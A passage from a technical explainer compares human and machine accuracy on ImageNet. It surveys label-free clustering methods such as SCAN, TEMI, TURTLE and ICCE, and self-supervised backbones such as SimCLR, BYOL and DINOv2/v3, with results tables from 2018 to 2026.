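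An observer who recognised everything in ImageNet's images and always guessed which object was labelled would score 87.9%, while one who picked at random among the classes present would score at most 72.6%. A real observer would score somewhere in between, because the labelled object is often, but not always, the most prominent one.

Systems trained on the labels can beat this ceiling by learning patterns in how ImageNet was labeled, including the mistakes. Beyer and colleagues give the example of the class "desktop computer", where a monitor, a keyboard and a desk each appear in more than three quarters of the photographs. A perfect observer choosing at random among the correct answers would give ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks in 2020 gave it 71% of the time.

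In the newer data, networks repeat outright errors in the original labels. EVA-02, a strong supervised network, matches the original label on 91.3% of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class. Given its accuracy on the new labels, it can have matched a correct original label on at most 88.5%. It therefore repeated an original label that the reviewers had judged wrong on at least 1,370 photographs, a third of all the photographs with such a label.

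A system that learns without labels has almost no way to pick up these habits, so it is less able to exceed the ceiling. The 70.4% clustering accuracy that Baydar and Akbas reached is much closer to what perfect recognition would score without knowledge of ImageNet's quirks than it is to 100%.

The choice of answer key matters just as much when comparing a machine with a person. The best model in Shankar and colleagues' table scores 86.4% on top-1 accuracy, 89.7% on ReaL accuracy and 95.5% on multi-label accuracy. Across their 72 networks, multi-label accuracy was typically about nine points higher than top-1. Comparing a self-supervised system's top-1 score of 86% with person E's multi-label score of 97% gives a gap of 11 points, most of which comes from the difference in scoring. Person E's top-1 accuracy would probably be in the 70s or 80s.

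Label errors matter more as a system's accuracy approaches 100%. Guo collected the 1,892 validation photographs that 66 supervised networks all get wrong and found that 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

### Distorted pictures and broader classes

Another way to compare people with machines is to stop asking for dog breeds and make the pictures harder to see. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 familiar ones, such as dog, chair, boat and fruit, and removed ambiguous photographs by hand. They distorted the pictures in six ways that are unlikely to appear in web images, for example by rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. Nineteen students did a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture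 for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and they received a cash bonus for good scores.

The best of 58 models matched or beat the best people. In earlier experiments of this kind, people had usually won, often by a wide margin. But the time limit makes this a test of quick recognition, whereas the people in Shankar's study could look at a picture for as long as they liked.

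A network can match people's average accuracy and still fail on pictures that nearly everyone recognises. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older set of experiments with 16 classes and 65 combinations of type and strength of distortion. Networks were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. The paper also measured how much more often two observers failed on the same pictures than their error rates alone would produce. By this measure, people's failures overlapped more with other people's than with any network's.

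### What a fair comparison would need

In all of these experiments, people could see the list of classes, and in the two ImageNet studies they could also see labelled photographs. Karpathy could look at 13 per class, or 13,000 in all, about as many as the 1% of labels that researchers give a network in the few-label tests. The five people in Shankar's study had practised with feedback and could look at 100,000, about 8% of the training set.

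The human scores are therefore results with labels, from people who had also spent their lives seeing and naming things. The closest match among machine results is a self-supervised network trained further on 1% to 10% of the labels. A linear probe learns from all 1.28 million labels, more than any of the people had. A clustering system gets no labeled examples or class names, so to match a human score from these studies it would have to do as well as people did on a harder task than theirs.

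People classify ImageNet images more accurately when they know the list of possible classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that, for nearly 40% of images, people selected another class at least as often as ImageNet's own label. They confused classes considerably less when they had to choose between several at once, because the alternatives showed them which distinctions mattered.

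A fair test of clustering would remove that help by giving people only a pile of photographs and the number of groups to form, with no names or examples. They could look through other unlabelled photographs first, since machines train on unlabelled photographs. A program would then match their groups to ImageNet's classes one-to-one and score them the same way it scores a machine's. Sorting all 50,000 validation photographs would take one person about 360 hours even at 26 seconds each, so a realistic test would use a sample, perhaps ten photographs from each of 100 classes. It would need several people, so that their groupings could be compared with each other as well as with ImageNet's. If two people sorting the same pile agree only 60% of the time, it makes little sense to expect a machine to agree with ImageNet 95% of the time.

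All of the accuracy studies above supplied the classes, so none of them measured how accurately people sort the images without them. For a rough estimate, suppose someone sorts the 590 object classes with 99% accuracy, as the best people did when given the list, but divides the 410 animal classes into only 50 everyday kinds, such as dogs, snakes and spiders. Each of those kinds can match only one ImageNet class, so the score would be about 63%. With 150 kinds of animal, it would be 73%. Both estimates are generous, because many photographs show several objects and the person wouldn't know which one to sort by.

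The 70.4% from Baydar and Akbas falls between the two. A machine may therefore already sort ImageNet's photographs about as well as an untrained person who isn't given the class names. If so, that is mainly because the machine separates breeds and species that most people would group together. The person would probably still do better on everyday objects such as chairs and teapots.

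## Methods that group images with no labels at all

In November 2025, Baydar and Akbas reported that their system, ICCE, sorted ImageNet into 1,000 groups with 70.4% accuracy. The record five years earlier was 39.9%, which Van Gansbeke and colleagues had reached with a system called SCAN. Most of the systems in between reuse SCAN's parts, and some change only one or two of them.

### How SCAN sorts photographs

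SCAN starts with a backbone trained on photographs without their labels. Later systems usually freeze the backbone and work only with its features.

The obvious way to turn features into groups is k-means. It places 1,000 centre points among the features, puts each photograph with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats. This doesn't work very well. *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (Amrani, Karlinsky and Bronstein, 2021) lists k-means results for eight self-supervised networks, with accuracy from 22.4% to 34.2%. One known weakness is that the groups are often very uneven in size.

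SCAN instead finds each photograph's nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the most similar features. Because neighbours are different photographs, a network can learn from them that a whippet on a couch and a whippet on a racetrack belong together. From two crops of one picture, it can learn only to ignore cropping and colour. Some neighbours, though, belong to a different class. In *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) found that, with one backbone on CIFAR-100, an average of 72% of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours shared its class, as did 66% of the nearest 50.

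Next comes a clustering head, a small network that turns a photograph's features into a list of probabilities, one per group. Training adjusts the head to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(1/|D|) × Σₓ Σₓ′ log⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ + λ × Σ꜀ Φ̄(c) log Φ̄(c)

- D is the set of training photographs and |D| is how many there are.
- x is a photograph in D, and x′ runs over its nearest neighbours.
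- Φ(x) is the head's list of probabilities for x, which add up to 1.
- ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is the probability that x and x′ land in the same group if each is assigned at random according to its own list.
- c runs over the groups, and Φ̄(c) is the average probability of group c over all of D.
- λ is a number that sets how much the second term counts.

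If there are three groups, the head might give one whippet photograph the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and its neighbour 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their dot product is 0.73, which adds 0.31 to the loss. If the head gave every group a probability of one third for both photographs, the pair would add 1.10. If it put them in different groups, with 0.9 on the first group for one and 0.9 on the second for the other, they would add 2.38. The first term is therefore lowest when the head assigns neighbours to the same group with high probability.

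That term alone can be minimised by a useless grouping that puts every photograph in one group, because all neighbours then agree perfectly and the term is zero. The second term prevents this by lowering the loss as the photographs spread across more groups. It is zero when one group has everything and −log 1,000, or −6.9, when 1,000 groups are equally full.

The second term also assumes that the classes are about equally common. That is exactly true of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs of each class, but it wouldn't be true of the pictures on someone's phone. ImageNet is an easy benchmark for these methods in this respect.

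In the last step, SCAN retrains the whole network on pseudo-labels. It keeps only the photographs that the head assigned to a group with high confidence, and uses those groups as labels for ordinary supervised training. Wrong neighbours cause some incorrect assignments in the earlier step, but the most confident assignments are less likely to be incorrect.

### What later systems changed

Amrani and colleagues dropped the separate stages. Their Self-Classifier trains the backbone and the groups together from scratch, by giving two altered versions of a photograph, x₁ and x₂, the same group. Its loss is

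ℓ(x₁, x₂) = −Σ꜀ a(c | x₂) × log b(c | x₁)

Here b is the network's probability that x₁ belongs in group c, divided by the total for that group over the current batch of photographs and multiplied by N/C, where N is the number of photographs in the batch and C is the number of groups. Dividing by the total makes a crowded group count for less. The other factor, a, compares how strongly the network assigns x₂ to each group, relative to the rest of the batch. If the network gave every photograph the same output, a and b would both be 1/C for every group and the loss would be log C, no better than a uniform guess. If it sorted the batch confidently into equal groups, the loss would be zero. The loss therefore encourages balanced groups without the second term that SCAN uses for this purpose.

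Self-Classifier reached 41.1% accuracy after 800 passes through ImageNet. After 200 passes, it was ahead of SCAN on normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index, but its accuracy was 39.4%, half a point below SCAN's. Amrani and colleagues describe this as already beating SCAN. Training also still made some use of neighbours, sometimes replacing an altered copy of a photograph with a similar photograph.

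Adaloglou and colleagues went back to a frozen backbone and neighbours and changed the loss. Their system, TEMI, scores a pair by

pmi(x, x′) = log Σ꜀ q(c | x) q(c | x′) / q(c)

where q(c | x) is the probability of group c for photograph x and q(c) is that group's share of all photographs. Without the division this would be SCAN's first term. With everything in one group the score is log 1, or 0. When two neighbours are firmly in the same one of 1,000 equal groups, it is log 1,000. They prove that if every picture belongs to exactly one class, and the pairs really do come from the same class, the best possible score gives the true classes, apart from their names.

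Real pairs are less reliable, so TEMI trains 50 heads at once and weights each pair by the average probability across heads that the two photographs share a group. On CIFAR-100, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.76 and wrong ones 0.40. The groups were still uneven, so Adaloglou and colleagues had to raise the product in the formula to the power 0.6 to weaken the pull towards agreement.

They also ran a fair comparison on ImageNet, with one backbone throughout:

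| Grouping method | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-means | 52.3% |
| SCAN's loss, 50 heads | 55.6% |
| TEMI's loss, one head, no pair weights | 57.5% |
| TEMI in full | 58.4% |

Three years of work on loss functions improved accuracy only a little. The full TEMI method beat SCAN's loss by about three percentage points and k-means by about six. Changing the backbone helped more. With TEMI as the grouping method, replacing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer (a newer design that cuts the picture into patches) raised accuracy from 45.2% to 58.4%, although both were trained with the same self-supervised method on the same photographs.

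Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, showed that more than 23 methods, including k-means and TEMI's loss, minimise one quantity:

loss = average over i of KL( p(· | i) ‖ q(· | i) )

For each photograph i, p(j | i) is the probability of picking photograph j as its neighbour according to the data, and q(j | i) is the probability of picking j by choosing one of i's groups and then a random member of that group. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they match. According to *Beyond I-Con* (2025), different ways of building p and q reproduce the losses of many existing methods.

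The framework also led to an improvement on TEMI, whose p gives probability only to the neighbours a program has found. That list leaves out most of the other whippets in ImageNet. Alshammari and colleagues therefore mix a little of the uniform distribution into p, so that an absent photograph counts as unlikely instead of impossible, and they add neighbours of neighbours. They report an 8% improvement over the previous best on ImageNet. Their result on the OpenCodePapers leaderboard is 67.5%, about six points above TEMI's best result and below two results from 2024.

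Both of those 2024 results come from TURTLE, the grouping method in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*. A simple linear classifier can usually learn human categories from the features of a good backbone, so TURTLE searches, without using neighbours, for groups that such a classifier learns easily.

1. A linear layer proposes group probabilities for a batch of 10,000 photographs.
2. A linear classifier trains for ten steps to reproduce that proposal from the same features.
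3. The program adjusts the proposal to make the classifier's remaining error smaller, while a balance term like SCAN's keeps the groups from collapsing into one.
4. It repeats this 6,000 times.

For two groups, and with some simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that this favours groupings with a wide margin, meaning a large gap between the boundary and the nearest photographs on either side. TURTLE can also use several backbones at once. Each backbone then gets its own classifier, and the groups have to be easy to learn in all of them. Once the features are ready, TURTLE takes under five minutes on ImageNet, compared with about 24 hours for the neighbour-based heads.

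### ICCE in detail

ICCE extends TEMI and uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone, the second-largest size. It has three stages.

In the first stage, Baydar and Akbas train 50 heads, as TEMI does, but let the number of neighbours vary. A photograph's neighbours are all the others whose features are similar enough to pass a cut-off of 0.3, or its closest 50 if fewer pass. Baydar and Akbas call the cut-off a distance threshold, but it works as a similarity threshold, because raising it admits fewer photographs. Their smaller changes include rescaling the heads' outputs so that each group gets an equal share of a batch (the Sinkhorn–Knopp method), and adding a term that uses the best guess for a neighbour as a pseudo-label for the photograph itself.

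They added the changes one at a time on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

| System | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|
| TEMI with the older DINO backbone | 79.4% |
| + DINOv2 backbone | 79.4% |
| + features from the last attention block | 79.8% |
| + batch normalisation, which rescales the features | 81.9% |
| + variable number of neighbours | 91.0% |
| + Sinkhorn–Knopp | 92.6% |
| + pseudo-label term | 93.2% |

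The better backbone made no difference at first, even though backbones mattered a lot in the TEMI experiments. DINOv2's advantage seems to be that its neighbours stay correct much further out, which doesn't help a system that uses only the 50 nearest. With the 0.3 threshold, a photograph has 941 neighbours on average, compared with roughly 1,285 training photographs per class, and 91% of them are from the right class. The 50 nearest are almost certainly even more accurate, but they are probably too alike to connect a whole class.

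The second stage combines the heads. TEMI keeps the head with the lowest loss and throws the other 49 away. ICCE can't simply take a vote, because the numbering is arbitrary, and the whippets might be group 1 for one head and group 5 for another. It looks instead for a consensus clustering, a single grouping λ* that shares as much information as possible with all of them:

λ* = the grouping λ that maximises Σᵢ NMI(λ, λ⁽ⁱ⁾)

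where λ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the grouping from head i and NMI is normalised mutual information, which needs no matching of names. Checking every grouping is impossible, so a standard program finds a good one by treating each group from each head as a link between its photographs and cutting as few links as it can.

The third stage uses the consensus groups as pseudo-labels for all the training photographs and trains an ordinary linear classifier to predict them from the same frozen features. Only this classifier is used on new photographs. The second and third stages together take about three hours on one graphics processor.

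ICCE's consensus step adds almost nothing to its ImageNet accuracy. Over five runs, the best head from the first stage averaged 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the full system scored 70.4%. On ImageNet-100, the last two stages raised a weak version of the first stage from 79.4% to 88.3% but left the strongest version's accuracy unchanged. When the heads are all good, they make the same mistakes, so combining them corrects little. The exception is the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.2%.

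The headline results for the other datasets need small corrections too. ICCE's 99.3% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, comes from the first stage, and the full system gets 99.2%. For CIFAR-100, the paper's abstract gives 89%, but its tables give 88.1%. Baydar and Akbas also tried a range of settings for the final classifier and reported the most accurate one, which lets in a little label information. The 70.2% doesn't depend on that choice, so it is the safer figure for ImageNet.

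### ImageNet accuracy from 2020 to 2025

The table gives results for all of ImageNet. ViT stands for vision transformer. The letters S, B, L and g indicate increasing model sizes, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. A dash marks a detail missing from the comparison that lists the result.

| Date | Method | Backbone | Backbone's training images | Groups | Clustering accuracy |
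|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | SCAN | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 39.9% |
| August 2020 | k-means on SimCLRv2 features | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 39.1% |
| August 2020 | k-means on SimCLRv2 features | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 1,500 | 46.0% |
| March 2021 | Self-Classifier | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 41.1% |
| 2022 | CoKe | – | – | 1,000 | 47.6% |
| March 2023 | TEMI | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 45.2% |
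| March 2023 | TEMI | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 58.4% |
| March 2023 | TEMI | ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 2023 | SeCu | – | – | 1,000 | 53.5% |
| February 2024 | MIM-Refiner | – | – | 1,000 | 67.4% |
| June 2024 | TURTLE | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 142 million selected web images | 1,000 | 69.1% |
| June 2024 | TURTLE | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 and CLIP ViT-L/14 | The same, plus 400 million captioned images | 1,000 | 72.9% |
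| April 2025 | I-Con | DINO family, ViT-L | – | 1,000 | 67.5% |
| November 2025 | ICCE | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 142 million selected web images | 1,000 | 70.4% |

Accuracy barely changed during 2021 but rose by about 20 points between early 2021 and early 2023, when Adaloglou and colleagues used transformers as the backbone for a clustering head. Excluding the result that used captions, it has risen three points since early 2024. ICCE uses a smaller backbone than TURTLE, so clustering methods have improved a little more than the last few rows show.

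ICCE's claim to be the first fully unsupervised method above 70% depends on the definition of "fully unsupervised", because TURTLE's 72.9% result is 17 months older. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* uses the term for sorting new images without being given labels or class names, regardless of how the backbone was trained. One of the two backbones behind the 72.9% is CLIP, which learned by matching photographs with their captions, and the paper's own list of backbones marks it as "weakly supervised". Baydar and Akbas count captions as supervision and leave that result out. TURTLE reached 69.1% on DINOv2 alone, so ICCE was the first to pass 70% under Baydar and Akbas's definition.

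Their definition is the better one for a question about learning without labels, since captions often amount to labels. But captions weren't a guaranteed advantage. When TURTLE combined DINOv2 with a small CLIP backbone, it scored 66.3%, almost three points lower than with DINOv2 alone. The large CLIP backbone added almost four. (The 72.9% is also a single figure, and the average over three runs was 72.4%.)

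Someone may well have passed 70.4% since November 2025. ICCE uses DINOv2, and Siméoni and colleagues had already released its successor, DINOv3, so rerunning the same method on the newer features might be enough to get a higher score.

### What the systems still get wrong

Most of the remaining mistakes are between similar classes. Baydar and Akbas looked at random groups from ICCE and found that the misplaced photographs usually belonged to a class closely related to the right one. Amrani and colleagues measured this for Self-Classifier by merging ImageNet's classes into broader ones and scoring it again:

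| Number of classes after merging | Self-Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (no merging) | 41.1% |
| 591 | 46.7% |
| 466 | 60.0% |
| 128 | 71.8% |
| 29 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 85.7% |

Broader classes are easier to guess correctly, so chance explains some of that rise. But a system that misclassified most photographs at the finest level still put about six in seven of them in the correct class when there were only ten broad classes.

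ICCE's accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, from 96.7% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet to 93.7% on 100 classes, 89.0% on 200 and 70.4% on all 1,000. In a larger set, each class has more classes that closely resemble it.

Much of the lost accuracy comes from wrong neighbours. When Baydar and Akbas replaced the neighbours with photographs that shared a label, ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.2%. The 71.5% is from a variant that smooths over several neighbours, which did better than the version behind the headline result. A linear probe on the same backbone gets 86.3%. So about ten of the 15 points between ICCE's best head and a classifier trained on all the labels come from not knowing which photographs belong together. Adaloglou and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100, where correct neighbours alone brought a simpler version of TEMI to 84.1%, against 85.3% for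 a linear probe.

The loss functions are therefore nearly good enough, and the hard part is finding the right neighbours. Better features probably won't fully solve this, because they can't show which differences people care about.

The adjusted Rand index reveals another fault, since it drops sharply when a few groups contain images from many classes. MIM-Refiner is almost six points more accurate than TEMI's best result, but its index is lower, at 40.5% against 48.4%, probably because some of its groups are far too big. ICCE's index is 58.6%, so its higher accuracy doesn't come with a lower index.

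### When nobody supplies the number of classes

All the accuracies in the table come from systems that were told how many groups to form. Baydar and Akbas tested ICCE with the wrong number, but it was off by only a fifth in either direction. The results on CIFAR-100 were much like those on the 100-class ImageNet subset: 88.1% with 120 groups, the same as with 100, and 74.7% with 80. If the matching was one-to-one, the 20 surplus groups held at most 12% of the pictures. This is reassuring, but someone with an unsorted collection could easily misjudge the number of groups by a factor of five.

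A few methods estimate the number of groups instead of being given it. DeepDPM (2022) splits and merges groups during training, while UNSEEN (2024) starts with too many and drops the unused ones. DeepDPM is the only one of these on the OpenCodePapers leaderboard for ImageNet, with 25% accuracy. SCAN, which was given the number of groups, had reached 39.9% two years earlier. DeepDPM also predates DINOv2, so its result is a weak guide to what is possible now.

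The most recent attempt, *Converge to Surprise* (Zhang and Liu, July 2026), makes two copies of each picture, one keeping only the pixels on the white squares of a chessboard pattern and the other only those on the black. A network assigns each copy to a group. If a share p of all copies goes to some group, two unrelated copies would both land there with probability p², and the training score measures how far the rate for two copies of the same picture exceeds that. When the copies always agree, the score is 0 with one group, 0.29 with two equal groups and 1.44 with ten. Splitting a group therefore raises the score as long as both copies of a picture still end up together, and an empty group adds nothing, so the number of groups can emerge from training without being set in advance.

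The score depends on how all the images are assigned to groups, so it is hard to improve by the usual small adjustments. Zhang and Liu instead try random changes to the network and favour those that raise the score, with periods of ordinary training on the groups found so far. They report the best results yet on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and USPS among methods that aren't given the number of classes. These datasets contain small grey pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, in ten classes each, and are much easier to group than photos of 120 breeds of dog.

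## Self-supervised features read out by a labelled classifier

Most of the best clustering systems rely on a backbone that another team trained without labels. Researchers usually measure the quality of such a backbone with a linear probe, which is trained on all of ImageNet's training labels. The best top-1 probe accuracy rose from 48.7% in 2018 to 88.4% in 2025.

Nearly all of these backbones learned from one or more of three kinds of task. Each task needs a way to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every photograph the same features.

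### Contrastive learning

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the best-known contrastive method. It works like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered copies of each, by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring.
2. Pass every copy through the backbone to get its features, then through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a list of 128 numbers.
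3. Adjust both networks so that two copies of one photograph get similar lists and copies of different photographs get different ones.

For copy i and its partner j, the loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the lists for copies i and k, which runs from −1 to 1. The sum covers every copy in the batch except i. The temperature τ sets how much the most similar copies dominate that sum.

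Suppose the batch has only two photographs, a whippet and a teapot, which makes four copies. The first whippet copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the other whippet copy, and 0.1 and 0.2 to the two teapot copies. With τ at 0.5, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.22 and 1.49, so the loss is −log(4.95/7.67), or 0.44. If the network had collapsed, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10, no better than picking the partner at random. With a batch of 4,096 photographs, the loss after a collapse would be 9.01. The copies of other photographs, called negatives, therefore prevent collapse.

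Negatives also do some harm. In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs, each photograph shares its class with about four others on average. The loss pushes the features of these photographs apart, even though classification is easier when they are close together.

The choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about whippets. Distorting the colours prevents this. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR with random crops as the only alteration, and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3%.

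After training, researchers throw away the projection head and keep the backbone's features, which score more than ten points higher in a probe than the head's output. The head seems to discard details that are unnecessary for the matching task. Chen and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of four orientations a picture was in. It was right 67.6% of the time using the backbone's features, but only 25.6% using the head's output, which is about chance.

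### Self-distillation

Grill and colleagues showed that a network can learn good features without negatives. Their system, BYOL, has an "online" network and a "target" network of the same design. Each receives a different altered copy of the photograph. The online network has one extra part, a predictor, which tries to guess the target network's output. The loss for a pair is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the guess and the output, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.4. Training changes only the online network. The target network follows slowly, because after each step its weights become

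target ← τ × target + (1 − τ) × online

where τ (a different τ from SimCLR's) starts at 0.996 and rises to 1.

If both networks gave the same output for every photograph, the loss would be zero, the lowest possible value. Nothing in the loss rules this out, yet BYOL doesn't collapse. Grill and colleagues removed or changed parts of it to find out why:

| Version of BYOL | Linear-probe top-1 accuracy |
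|---|---|
| Complete | 72.5% |
| No predictor | 0.2% |
| Target always identical to the online network | 0.3% |
| Target is a random network that never changes | 18.8% |

The second and third versions collapsed, scoring close to the 0.1% expected by chance. The result in the last row led to BYOL. The random network used as the target scored only 1.4% with its own features, so a network can learn better features than its target has. BYOL repeats that step continuously.

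Grill and colleagues suspect that collapse is possible but unstable. If the predictor stays close to optimal, an online network that discards information makes the target harder to predict, so training pushes the network to keep that information. They found some support for this when they removed the slow target and made the predictor learn faster, which still gave 66.5% accuracy. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation in *Run Away From your Teacher*. They prove that, under certain conditions, BYOL is equivalent to a method that pulls the representations of two copies of a photograph together and explicitly discourages collapse by pushing the network away from its own slow-moving average.

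The backbones behind most recent clustering results descend from DINO, published in 2021. Its student and teacher networks score each crop against many learned prototypes and turn the scores into probabilities. The loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over the prototypes. The teacher is again a slow average of the student. To stop one prototype from getting the highest probability for every photograph, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores. It also sharpens the teacher's probabilities, which could otherwise flatten until every prototype was equally likely.

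DINOv2 has 128,000 prototypes and adds a penalty that spreads the features out. The penalty is the average of −log d, where d is the distance from a photograph's features to the nearest others in the batch, so it grows without limit as two photographs' features get closer. In a test by Oquab and colleagues, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by only half a point, from 85.3% to 85.8%, but it improved searches for pictures of the same landmark by eight points.

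### Masked prediction

A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into patches, hides most of them and learns to predict the missing pixels from the visible ones. There is little risk of collapse, in which a network gives every image the same features, because such a network couldn't reconstruct different images.

But redrawing fur or a tiled floor requires detail that has little to do with the class. The largest MAE network reached 76.6% with a linear probe, but its nearest-neighbour score in Oquab and colleagues' tests was only 49.4%. A much smaller DINO network scored 79.2% and 78.6% on the same two measures. MAE's features evidently contain much of the information needed to tell classes apart, but they don't place photographs of one class close together. That makes them a poor starting point for clustering, and researchers usually fine-tune them instead.

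I-JEPA still hides regions of the image but predicts their features instead of their pixels. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that this works without reconstructing the image or using hand-designed alterations such as colour distortion. Because the features are learned, collapse becomes possible again. To prevent this, I-JEPA uses a predictor and a slowly updated copy of its encoder, much as BYOL does. A later variant, C-JEPA, adds another safeguard.

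DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine self-distillation with masked prediction of features. Masked prediction matters mostly for tasks such as outlining objects. Without it, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy dropped by only half a point.

### Accuracy from 2018 to 2026

All figures here are top-1 accuracy with a linear probe, taken from each system's own paper. OpenCodePapers collects many of these figures in a dated leaderboard. "2× wide" and "4× wide" mean each layer is two or four times its usual width.

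| Date | System | Network | Parameters | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | CPC | ResNet-101 | 44 million | ImageNet | 48.7% |
| November 2019 | MoCo | ResNet-50, 4× wide | 375 million | ImageNet | 68.6% |
| February 2020 | SimCLR | ResNet-50, 4× wide | 375 million | ImageNet | 76.5% |
| June 2020 | BYOL | ResNet-200, 2× wide | 250 million | ImageNet | 79.6% |
| April 2021 | DINO | ViT-B/8 | 80 million | ImageNet | 80.1% |
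| November 2021 | iBOT | ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 14 million from the larger ImageNet collection | 82.3% |
| January 2022 | ReLICv2 | ResNet-200, 2× wide | 250 million | ImageNet | 80.6% |
| April 2023 | DINOv2 | ViT-g/14 | 1.1 billion | 142 million selected web images | 86.5% |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 | ViT-7B/16 | 6.7 billion | About 1.7 billion, mostly selected from Instagram | 88.4% |
| July 2026 | LingBot-Vision | Giant ViT | – | 161 million selected images | 86.3% |

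The leaderboard also dates a 71.5% result from CPC's successor to May 2019, but that figure comes from a later version of the paper. The first version had 61.0%.

DINOv3's 88.4% still appears to be the highest figure for a backbone trained without labels or captions. LingBot-Vision, the 2026 system in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, was trained to favour object boundaries over class, so it was not an attempt to beat that figure. In that paper's tests, DINOv2 scored 87.0% and DINOv3 87.9%, whereas Siméoni and colleagues, who built DINOv3, got 87.3% and 88.4%. Image size and how people train the probe can therefore shift a score by half a point or more, so smaller differences between papers mean little. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, but for a network trained partly on captioned images.

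DINOv3's developers released a ready-made ImageNet classifier only for the largest network. For the five smaller vision transformers, they reported accuracy only on the corrected ReaL labels. In *CanViT* (2026), outside researchers trained new probes for those five, and all matched or beat the official figures.

Fine-tuned results belong in a separate series, because fine-tuning uses the labels to change the backbone as well as the classifier. Facebook AI announced a fine-tuned score of 84.2% for SEER, its network trained on a billion Instagram images, but SEER scored 77.5% with a linear probe. Fine-tuning raised BYOL's standard ResNet-50 from 74.3% to 77.7%, and DINOv2, tested on larger images, from 86.7% to 88.9%.

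Some of the papers also give top-5 accuracy, which allows a comparison with Karpathy's 5.1% error. BYOL's best network had a top-5 error of 5.2% in June 2020. A year later, a network called EsViT got it down to 4.5%. Self-supervised features with a labelled probe thus passed the famous human score in 2021, six years after supervised networks did. (The margin is within the uncertainty of Karpathy's score, as it was for the first supervised network to pass it.)

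DINOv3's score on the stricter human tests can only be estimated roughly. The best network in Shankar and colleagues' study scored about six points higher on multi-label accuracy than on ReaL. DINOv3's ReaL accuracy is 90.4%, so its multi-label accuracy on the validation photographs is probably around 96%, near the top of the range for the five trained people.

### Supervised networks of the same size

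Chen and colleagues announced that SimCLR matched a supervised ResNet-50. It did, at 76.5%, but with a network that had about 16 times as many parameters. A fairer comparison uses one design for both:

| Network | Supervised | Self-supervised, with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5%, or 78.9% with stronger training | SimCLR 69.3%, BYOL 74.3%, ReLICv2 77.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4× wide | 78.9% | SimCLR 76.5%, BYOL 78.6%, ReLICv2 79.4% |
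| ViT-S | 79.8% | DINO 77.0%, DINOv2 81.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | MAE 68.0%, DINO 78.2%, DINOv2 84.5% |

The supervised figures for the two vision transformers come from *ViTAMINS* (2026). The DINO entries use 16-pixel patches and the DINOv2 entries use 14-pixel patches. The smaller patches help DINOv2 a little.

*Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) presents ReLICv2 as the first self-supervised method to beat a standard supervised baseline in a like-for-like comparison across a wide range of ResNets. Its ResNet-50 reaches 77.1%, which is 0.6 points above the usual supervised figure but 1.8 points below a stronger supervised result that Grill and colleagues had cited a year and a half earlier. The paper's subtitle asks whether a system can outperform supervised learning "without labels on ImageNet", but the 77.1% comes from a probe that used every label in the training set.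 ReLICv2 did show that labels were no longer needed to train a ResNet backbone about as good as an ordinary supervised one.

DINOv2's small networks beat the supervised ones by more, but the comparison is uneven. DINOv2's were trained to imitate its largest network, which had trained on 142 million images, while the supervised networks were trained only on ImageNet.

At the largest sizes, the two approaches perform similarly. Siméoni and colleagues list 89.5% accuracy for a supervised network with 22 billion parameters, trained on several billion labelled images, and 88.4% for DINOv3, which has less than a third as many parameters. The test procedures differed slightly. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult pictures of objects, DINOv3 leads by 79.0% to 74.3%. Supervised training was further ahead when fine-tuning was allowed, with a record of 91.1% by 2023, according to Oquab and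 colleagues.

### How much the labels contribute

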